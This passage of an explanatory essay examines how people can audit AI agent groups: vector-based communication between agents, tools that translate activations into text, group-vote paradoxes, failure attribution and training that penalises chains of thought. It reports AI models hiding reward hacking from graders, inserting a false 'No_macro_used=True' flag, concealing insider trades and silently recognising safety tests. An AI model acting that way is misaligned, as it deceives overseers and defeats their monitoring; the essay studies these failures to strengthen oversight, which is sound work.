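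Such a rule would ban "mouthless action-change", another phrase from the Emergence report, and strings of numbers sent in place of words. It would not have caught the Qwen agents that called colourless objects red and green, because those words were already plain English. Developers could also make agents define a term when they first use it in a special sense, but an agent that has picked up a private meaning from its group may not recognise that the meaning is special.

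## Agents that exchange vectors instead of words

An auditor can work out what "cold read" means because the agents wrote it down. Agents can also skip words and send each other the numbers their models compute with, in which case the transcript contains no messages to interpret.

### Between reading and writing

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It turns each token of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether the earlier text mentions a loan or a river. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

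Picking a token throws away most of what the vector contains. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B computes with vectors of 5,120 numbers but writes one token at a time, chosen from about 150,000. In the loan example, the income agent's vector might reflect the size of the commission, how regular it was and how recently the applicant changed jobs, but if the agent writes "uncertain", the next agent gets only that word.

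The model also stores some of its work in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. For each token, the cache holds two vectors per layer, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is and takes information from the value. A second copy of the same model can load the cache and continue as if it had processed the text itself.

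### LatentMAS step by step

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use this store to connect agents. In their system, LatentMAS, four copies of one model work on a question in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The system needs no extra training, unlike most earlier ones that pass internal states between models.

The planner reads the question and its instructions. Where it would normally pick a token, it feeds its last vector back in as the next input. The vectors that come out of a model follow a different pattern from those that go in, so the system first converts them:

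e = hW,

where h is the vector that came out, e is the new input and W is a table of numbers. The system calculates W once, choosing it so that the output vector for each token in the vocabulary lands as close as possible to the input vector for the same token. This conversion raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points on three tests.

The planner repeats the step without writing any text. Accuracy was highest with about 40 to 80 repetitions. The system then copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it before the critic's own cache. The critic has the question and all the planner's vectors, adds its own vectors and passes the whole cache on. Only the solver, the last agent in the chain, writes text.

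Zou and colleagues prove that, after the transfer, the critic computes exactly what it would have computed if it had processed the planner's inputs itself. The proof relies on both agents running the same model. Agents on different models would need a trained adapter between them.

They also estimate how much more a vector can carry than a token. Suppose each of the 5,120 numbers stands for one concept that is present, absent or reversed. There are then 3⁵¹²⁰ possible vectors, while a text of n tokens from a vocabulary of V can take Vⁿ forms. To match a single vector, the text needs at least

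n = 5,120 × log 3 / log V ≈ 471 tokens.

This is how much would fit into a vector if the assumption holds. A model may put less there, and the measured gains are far smaller.

### What the agents gained

The researchers ran nine tests in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen3-8B on 198 graduate-level science questions.

| | Single model | Four agents using text | Four agents using vectors |
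|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Running time in seconds | 813 | 5,771 | 854 |
| Tokens written | 6,435 | 17,986 | 4,571 |

Across the tests, LatentMAS was on average at least four times as fast as agents that exchanged text, and it produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. Time is the better measure of the saving, because the token count covers only what the last agent wrote and omits the other agents' vector steps.

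The paper's headline accuracy gain of 14.6 per cent compares LatentMAS with a single model. Against agents using text, Zou and colleagues report smaller average gains of 2.8 per cent for the chain of four and 4.6 per cent for a design in which three specialists report to a summariser. Even these averages seem high, since the individual Qwen results in the paper show average gains of about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. On the two competition mathematics tests, which have 30 problems each, a gain of 3.3 points means one more problem solved.

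One compromise is to let agents reason in text, which an auditor can read, and then pass on their caches. The researchers tried this on three tests with Qwen3-8B, and it scored below both LatentMAS and agents that used only text on all three. On medical exam questions, for example, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with the compromise, 75.0 with text only and 75.3 with LatentMAS.

### Numbers and actions

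If the bank's agents worked this way, the income agent would take perhaps 40 vector steps, or about 200,000 numbers, not counting the keys and values at every layer. The bank's records would still show which files the agents opened, how they used other software and that they refused the loan. The records would contain no sentence about leaving out the commission, because no agent would have written one.

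An auditor could still have the bank raise the commission in the file, run the agents again and see whether the decision changed. Vector steps have an advantage in this test because they involve no random choice of tokens, so the same model should produce nearly the same vectors from the same input.

But this requires a working copy of the model, and the Hugging Face investigators did not have one for the model behind most of the attack. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither the investigators' 91-page report nor OpenAI's report mentions activations or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. As far as the reports show, nobody looked at that model's activations during the incident.

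Zou and colleagues offer auditors a "debug mode". Each agent produces its vectors as usual and also writes a text from the same starting point for people to read. The next agent receives only the vectors. In one example, a doll costs as much as three action figures, but the refiner's text wrongly added the price of a toy car, and the solver made the same mistake in its final answer.

The researchers then compared 100 such texts with the final answers. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the researchers claim. They take it as proof that the text is a reliable guide to the vectors, but a hard question could cause errors in both even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The doll example is more convincing because the same unusual mistake appeared in both.

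Wrong answers were also much rarer in normal use than in this sample. The larger Qwen model got about 95 per cent of these school mathematics questions right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 48 wrong, and the texts would contain errors in about 43 of those cases. They would also contain errors in about 36 of the 952 cases it got right. Nearly half of the texts with errors would therefore be false alarms, and somebody would have to read all 1,000 texts to find the errors.

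### What people mean by neuralese

Newspapers and AI companies call this kind of exchange "neuralese", though the word has several meanings. Baronchelli traces it to a 2017 paper by Andreas and colleagues, who suggested it as a name for the vectors that agents learned to send each other. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future, it refers to a single model reasoning for longer without writing its thoughts down. LatentMAS uses neuralese in both senses. Microsoft's broader definition covers any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them, which could include written text that people can't make sense of.

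The difference matters when someone claims that neuralese is already in use. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were beginning to communicate in it. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, notes that researchers have seen it in controlled experiments, but Smith did not say which agents use it or how widely. This is weak evidence that commercial products exchange vectors. LatentMAS needs direct access to the model's cache, so a customer using an ordinary text interface couldn't set it up, though the company that runs the model has that access.

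There is better evidence that leading models do more of their own reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes make written reasoning a less complete record of how a model reasons, but neither shows that agents pass vectors to one another.

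### Translating activations into text

Researchers have built several tools for reading activations. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect what the model writes later, and uses these estimates to list the concepts present at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The improved version still gives the reader separate words to piece together.

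Other tools describe activations in sentences. *LatentQA* trains a translator model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. For instance, a researcher tells a model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next reply, records its activations and asks the translator what the model is about to discuss. This training requires questions that somebody can already answer. The translator can also use cues in a question to invent a plausible answer. When Anthropic's researchers trained translators of this type, rewording the questions shifted scores by as much as 10 per cent.

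Their alternative does not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

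‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. The reconstructor learns to make better guesses, while the verbaliser earns a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better guesses. The researchers report the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code that scores well but that people can't read. In early runs, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of the text behind each activation. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with these changes, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

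### Testing a translation without an answer key

Nobody can look up what an activation means, so the researchers tested the translations indirectly. In one test, they edited a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, adjusted related words to fit, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line about a mouse or a house. This shows that the description captured some of what the model used, but not all of it.

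A translation can also lead to other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The same tool suggested that Claude often recognises safety tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this recognition in 16 per cent of runs of a destructive coding test, although the model never mentioned it in writing, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed the same, as expected if the tool detects real suspicion. However, the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects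 it is being tested.

In another test, the researchers used a model that others had trained to have a hidden motive. It did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that a faulty scoring system rewarded them. An auditing agent with the translator, but without access to the training data, found this motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents with other tools found it in less than 3 per cent.

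The descriptions also contain many false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Further training did not make such errors less common. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough for this test to verify individual claims.

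Auditors would find these errors harder to catch when agents exchange vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could compare the description with the text the model had read. In LatentMAS, the later agents receive mostly vectors, so if a translator invented a message from the planner, auditors would have no original text to check it against. A translator trained on ordinary text might also do worse on vectors that a model has fed back to itself many times.

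Translation also takes a lot of computation, since the translator generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. In LatentMAS, three agents that take 40 steps each produce 120 vectors. At 300 tokens per vector, translating them would take 36,000 tokens, about eleven times as many as the text-based agents generated for a typical school mathematics question. An auditor would probably have to translate only a sample of the vectors.

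Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. But Anthropic's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

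### Should agents have to use human language?

The case for such a rule starts from the claim that people need to know why agents act, as well as what they do, before they can safely give them much power. The easiest way to get evidence of their reasons is to read what they write. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If agents stop writing, people lose that evidence, and translation can't yet replace it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. On this argument, agents should keep to human language at least until translation is reliable.

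Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models to use neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Its December 2026 report, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, argues that developers should give agents more autonomy in AI research only if people can monitor them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read*, the legal limits Microsoft has asked for are on "the most dangerous AI capabilities", and it also wants governments to test leading models before release. IBTimes UK, however, reported in the headline of *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) that the company wants neuralese banned.

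The rule would be a greater burden for some kinds of work than for others. Going by the LatentMAS results, the bank would lose very little accuracy by keeping its agents to text, and an applicant would hardly notice if a decision took four minutes instead of one. A company whose agents do research around the clock would lose far more from working at a quarter of the speed. Its competitors would also have a reason to break the rule, which is an argument for making it law. The burden may grow, because larger models use longer vectors and so lose more information when they have to write in text.

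The main objection to requiring agents to communicate in words is that readable text can still mislead. Agents can give ordinary words private meanings, and a chain of thought can leave out what mattered. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added "No_macro_used=True" to its code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text, the text described this addition as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Requiring words would not have helped, because everything the model wrote was already readable.

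This is a good reason not to rely on text alone, and Microsoft itself calls for independent evidence of what agents do, but it doesn't justify giving text up. A model that writes in English still computes with vectors, so an auditor with access to the model can translate its activations and compare them with what it wrote. That comparison exposed the false line about macros. If agents exchanged only vectors, the auditor could still translate them but would have nothing to compare the translation with.

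To enforce the rule, an inspector would also need access to the software that connects the agents. LatentMAS gives its final answer in ordinary text, so a customer or regulator who sees only the answers could not tell whether the agents had exchanged words or vectors.

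## Asking a group of agents why it decided

An auditor could ask the agents for their reasons instead of reading transcripts or translating activations. With a group, this can fail even if every agent answers accurately, because there may be no reason for the decision that most members share.

Suppose a bank grants a loan only if the applicant's income is stable and the property she pledges as collateral is adequate. Three agents judge both conditions and then vote on the loan.

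| | Is the income stable? | Is the collateral adequate? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent applies the bank's rule correctly, and the group refuses the loan by two votes to one. If the applicant asks why, the bank can't truthfully say that the group found her income unstable or her collateral inadequate, because a majority of the agents accepted each condition for granting the loan.

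### A theorem about group judgements

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If the judges split like the agents in the table, the defendant wins when the court votes directly on liability, but loses when it votes separately on the contract and the breach and decides liability from those results. In another example, all three workers in a group refuse to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device, although a majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so.

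Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60 per cent of a thousand agents find the income stable and, independently, 60 per cent find the collateral adequate. Only about 36 per cent will find both conditions met, so the group will refuse the loan despite clear majorities for each condition.

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each member's judgements are complete (the member accepts every statement or its opposite), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows). They then look for a rule that turns the members' judgements into group judgements with the same three properties, and ask it to meet three conditions:

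- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view of a statement depends only on the members' views of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule can do all this for a group of two or more that has to judge two separate statements and their combination.

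For three agents, the loan table proves it. Two agents accept that the income is stable, two that the collateral is adequate, and two that the conditions are not both met. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, by completeness it must accept that both conditions are met. This implies that the income is stable, which the group has rejected.

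A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, and its choice affects what explanation it can offer. If a single agent decides for everyone, its reasons are the group's reasons, but the other agents influence the decision only as far as that agent considers their views. The bank could instead have the agents vote only on the conditions and let ordinary software work out the result. The applicant in the table would then get her loan, and every refusal would come with a reason that most agents accept. However, the bank would sometimes lend when most of its agents would refuse.

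Requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each statement would also prevent contradictions here, but no statement in the table has that much support, so the group would decide nothing. Discussion might lead the agents to agree, though agents can also agree because they copy one another.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, as List and Pettit set aside degrees of confidence, and it shows only that some combinations of votes cause trouble. If every combination of answers to the two questions were equally likely, three agents would produce the pattern in the table in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. But an auditor who asks "the group" for its reason can't know beforehand whether it has one, and an agent that answers for the group will probably give one anyway. It is safer to collect each agent's judgement on each condition and the rule that combined those judgements.

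### What agents say about their own part

An auditor who questions the agents one by one avoids that puzzle but has to rely on what each says about itself. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* compares such statements with behaviour in a game that people had played before. Players choose one of nine locations in a line. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4 and location 9 is worth 81, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and a player who is attacked loses 10 points. Players know what each location is worth but have to learn how likely an attack is.

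Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent predicted the other's choice and made its own in private, and the pair ended up halfway between the two choices. Each agent then rated its share of the credit or blame on a five-point scale from "completely my partner" to "completely me". The researchers ran 400 pairs, all on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with 764 people. Short statements in the instructions made some agents bolder than others.

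The agents' choices moved towards their partners', as people's had, but the agents reacted less to each other from round to round. For each step between partners, a person moved about 0.37 of a step closer in the next round, and an agent moved about 0.08. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the researchers found no clear sign that agents did.

Agents split the responsibility equally in 74 per cent of their ratings. In the rest, an agent that had chosen a riskier location than its partner tended to claim a larger share, much as people did. But the ratings did not show how much an agent took its partner into account. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences tended less to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (a correlation of −0.25). For agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, which could be chance, once the researchers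 allowed for the distance between the partners' choices.

The paper warns that oversight based on such self-reports could mislead. That advice is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only modestly. The same adjustment also lowered the human correlation, to −0.13, so people's ratings were not much of a guide either. The agents all ran on one fairly old model and could answer only with a number, so the experiment did not test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

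The instructions were more informative than the ratings. When they played alone, agents told to lean towards the bolder option chose location 7.2 on average, while the most cautious group chose 3.1. An auditor could find the cause of that difference by reading two sentences of the prompt.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a group gets something wrong, an auditor may want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers often test methods for this on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 records of failed runs, 58 from the Magentic-One system and 126 from groups that another program assembled. Human experts reviewed the records in several rounds until they agreed on the agent and step at fault.

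The step to find is the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). If the bank's data agent misreads a payslip at step 4, the income agent uses the wrong figure at step 9, and the deciding agent wrongly refuses the loan at step 20, the step to find is step 4. A method that picks step 6, where the data agent posted something harmless, identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

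The benchmark's creators tried showing a model the whole record at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the part left to search. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports best results of 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

Results from 2026 are better at finding the step with the error, but still poor. In a test of the step-by-step method in *DeFA* (2026), three models found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of the runs and the agent that made the error in 41 to 47 per cent. With only 184 runs, the differences between the models could be chance. In about 60 per cent of the runs, the model's answer was within three steps of the right one, so a person who read that step and the three on either side would find the error. This would save a lot of reading but miss the error in the other 40 per cent or so.

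More elaborate methods trace how an error passes from one step to the next. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method finds the exact step at fault more often than the other methods compared, on both parts of Who&When. All of the methods, including its own, still identify the agent at fault much more often than the step.

The benchmark's agents ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and newer agents may make less obvious mistakes. Its labels are also experts' judgements after the fact. In a successor, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known because its creators took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept the ones that then failed. The collection has 12,326 runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). But a method that finds planted errors may do less well on errors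 that agents make by themselves.

An auditor may not know the correct answer, for example when a group of agents refuses a loan. *BLADE* (2026) therefore gives the methods it tests the task and the record, but not the correct answer. It also removes notes in the records that would reveal where somebody planted the error.

Another approach is to ask the agents themselves which of them caused a failure. In *POIROT* (2026), they vote on it. In two versions of the vote, their combined votes identified the agent at fault in five of six scenarios with planted faults. In another version, the agents followed one another, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would have been.

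Sometimes no single agent is responsible for a failure. Suppose the bank should have granted the loan described in the table. Correcting either agent B's view of the collateral or agent C's view of the income would have changed the outcome. If auditors always blamed the earliest decisive error, they would blame whichever of the two agents posted first. Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some of its runs, and an audit report should likewise be able to name more than one agent.

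### Records an agent cannot change

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey of research on trading agents, treats an agent's stated reasons as "a claim to test, not a record". It ranks evidence as a financial auditor would. The agent's account is the weakest evidence, like a manager's assurance that the books are in order. The other kinds, from weakest to strongest, are internal logs, reruns of the decision, inspection of the model, and outside confirmation, for example from a broker.

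The survey illustrates this with an invented trade. Someone plants an altered headline announcing an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia, and an agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. A loss on day 9 leads to a review. The agent reports that the upgrade pointed to higher prices and that it holds 3,000 shares. But the original news feed never carried the headline, and the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, because only 800 of the second order went through.

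The agent in this story did buy because of the headline, so an auditor could have established that its explanation was faithful and still missed the forgery. In other cases the explanation is false. The survey cites an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 play a trader and gave it inside information. The model usually made the illegal trade and mostly concealed the reason in its reports to the manager.

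If an agent can rewrite its log afterwards, even a detailed log is just another statement by the agent. One way to prevent this is to follow US rules for brokers, which require electronic records to be kept either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which the firm can recreate anything altered or deleted. For a group of agents, the log should also show which agent passed each belief to which other agent, so that a reviewer can trace the headline from the analyst that read it to the trader that acted on it. In the loan vote, ordinary software could store each agent's answers to the two questions as they arrive.

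Secure storage proves that an agent wrote something, but not that it was true. Rerunning the agents with a changed input can test a stated reason, but the results are noisy. In one study in the survey, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. If the bank's agents repeat theirs 80 per cent of the time, a single changed result means little, since one rerun in five would change anyway. The auditor would learn more from ten reruns with the original file and ten with the altered one. If the agents granted the loan twice in the first set and nine times in the second, the altered input very probably mattered. The bank also has to record which model version it used, because suppliers sometimes update models without notice.

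Researchers have made little progress on such records. The survey checks whether each study recorded five things: the inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the purpose behind each order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. This count is provisional because it relies on abstracts or summaries for some of the studies. The survey also proposes an AI auditor, which nobody has tested yet. It would be able to read the records but not alter them, run on a different family of models from the agents it audits, and cite a record for every finding.

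### What a court asks of an explanation

The person affected by a decision needs something much shorter than an auditor's file. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what European Union law entitles that person to. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and supplied information suggesting that her credit was very good, which appeared to contradict the assessment.

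An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her. An expert appointed by that second court wanted the firm to disclose several things, including her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

The Court of Justice based its answer on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. A person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and clear about which of their data the system used. Its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and a company can't use the complexity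 of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

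The bank in the earlier example, whose five agents argued about an applicant's commission, would fail this test if it sent her all five transcripts, because they describe every step. It could send only the deciding agent's sentence, that repayments would exceed 35 per cent of her reliable income, which is short enough but doesn't tell her that the bank left out her commission. It would do better to explain that it counted only 2,700 of her 3,000 euros because she had recently changed jobs, and that with the commission, repayments would have been 33 per cent of her income, below the limit. She could then reply with proof that she earns the commission every month.

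The three-agent vote is harder to explain, but the bank can still explain it. It could write that three automated assessors each checked her income and her collateral, that one doubted the income and another the collateral, and that she would have got the loan if either doubt had been resolved. This describes the procedure the bank applied, without inventing a reason for the group. She may well be dissatisfied that she lost the loan when most of the assessors accepted each condition. That is a good argument for having the agents vote on each condition rather than on the loan, and the bank would do better to consider it before setting them up.

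This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose loan officers really make the decisions may fall outside it. The ruling also gives the applicant no obvious way to check an explanation herself. The woman in Vienna had reason to be suspicious because the firm described her credit as good after she was refused a phone contract because of its assessment. An applicant who received a letter about commission would have no such reason, even if the agents had refused the loan on other grounds. Before sending the letter, the bank should rerun the agents several times with the commission counted. The letter is wrong if they still refuse the loan about as often as before.

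## Training models to explain themselves

Rerunning decisions to test explanations is slow, so developers would prefer agents that explain themselves truthfully to begin with. They could try to train for this by rewarding some explanations and penalising others, as they already do with behaviour. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally done something similar, and the model kept cheating but mentioned it less.

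### Google's accidental penalty

The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. The grader took points off for reward hacking, but by mistake it also had access to the model's chain of thought, so the model could lose points for what it wrote there as well as for what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

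Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

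Suppose the model hacked 100 of every 1,000 attempts at first, and its hacks then increased by 26 per cent, as the typical features did. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model's use of words about hacking fell much more than its mentioned hacks would have, perhaps because it used fewer words for each hack or stopped discussing hacks it had considered and rejected. Anyone who measured progress by those words would have thought the training had succeeded.

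A chain of thought that didn't mention hacking had also become weaker evidence of honest work. On the same assumptions, about 1.2 per cent of the attempts with no such mention were hacks at the start, and about 5 per cent were at the end.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Both percentages come from one small run that was not part of any released model, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. OpenAI researchers had deliberately tested for the same pattern in 2025 and found it, as they reported in *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for chain of thought). In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi quotes their warning that direct pressure on the chain of thought can quickly teach agents to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave.

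### What the penalty rewarded

An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent earns 1 point if its program passes a test. Honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time, and cheating always passes. The grader deducts 0.8 points for each cheat it detects. If it can read the agent's chain of thought, it detects 90 per cent of the cheats admitted there. From the code alone, it detects only 10 per cent.

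| Average score | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheat and mention it | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Cheat and keep silent | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, honesty scores higher than admitted cheating, as the developer wanted, but silent cheating scores more than twice as high as honesty. Some of the agent's attempts happen to leave out the sentence that reveals the cheating. Those attempts score higher, so training makes them more common, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone.

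If the grader sees only the code, the agent has the same incentive to cheat but no incentive to hide it. The agent still behaves badly, but its chain of thought shows the cheating, and the developer can use that evidence to repair the test.

### The same mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other developers have accidentally exposed chains of thought to their graders. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models, against company policy. An automated search of past runs found the mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error at Anthropic affected about 8 per cent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

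OpenAI found no clear sign of damage. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' results on a test of how easily their reasoning can be monitored barely changed. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees and judges that this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra worry about releasing the models.

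The remaining worry concerns rare admissions. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, this would involve only 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect so small an effect, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop writing such things. Redwood Research puts the probability of something like this at perhaps 3 per cent.

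One reader of the post about Anthropic doubted that Anthropic's error had any effect, because it was confined to tasks such as office work, computer use and some science problems, where a grader should judge the result and not the model's reasoning. Someone replied that a grader that reads about a plan to cheat will naturally mark the attempt down, even if its job is only to judge the result. The Google run makes this more plausible, although the grader in that run was already penalising hacks.

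Looking for such errors takes little effort. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen grader inputs is almost certain to notice an error that affects 8 per cent of them, but would probably have missed an earlier error at Anthropic that affected fewer than one in 10,000. To find rare errors like that one, the post suggests using software that alters only the chain of thought in an attempt and checks whether the score changes.

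### Planting a hint

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the decision, so they usually introduce an influence themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The bank could do this with its deciding agent by taking 100 files that the agent refused and adding a note to each saying that a senior manager would like the loan granted. Suppose the agent now grants 40 of them. Some of these changes may be chance, so the bank also tries an irrelevant note about the file's scan date, and the agent grants 4. The manager's note therefore accounts for about 36 changes. If only 9 explanations mention the manager, and the others cite ten years of punctual payments, the agent's explanations are faithful in about 9 out of 36 cases, or 25 per cent.

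Real models did about as badly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in exam questions, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the file's data. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Training that rewarded only correct answers made mentions slightly more common, but *Vestigial reasoning in RL* notes that the improvement soon levelled off.

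Influences acquired in training can stay hidden in the same way. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a small model to judge loan applications with a crude bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide by nationality or gender alone but rarely gave either as a reason. The researchers describe this work as incomplete, but it should still worry a bank that trains its agents on past decisions, which may contain a bias nobody intended.

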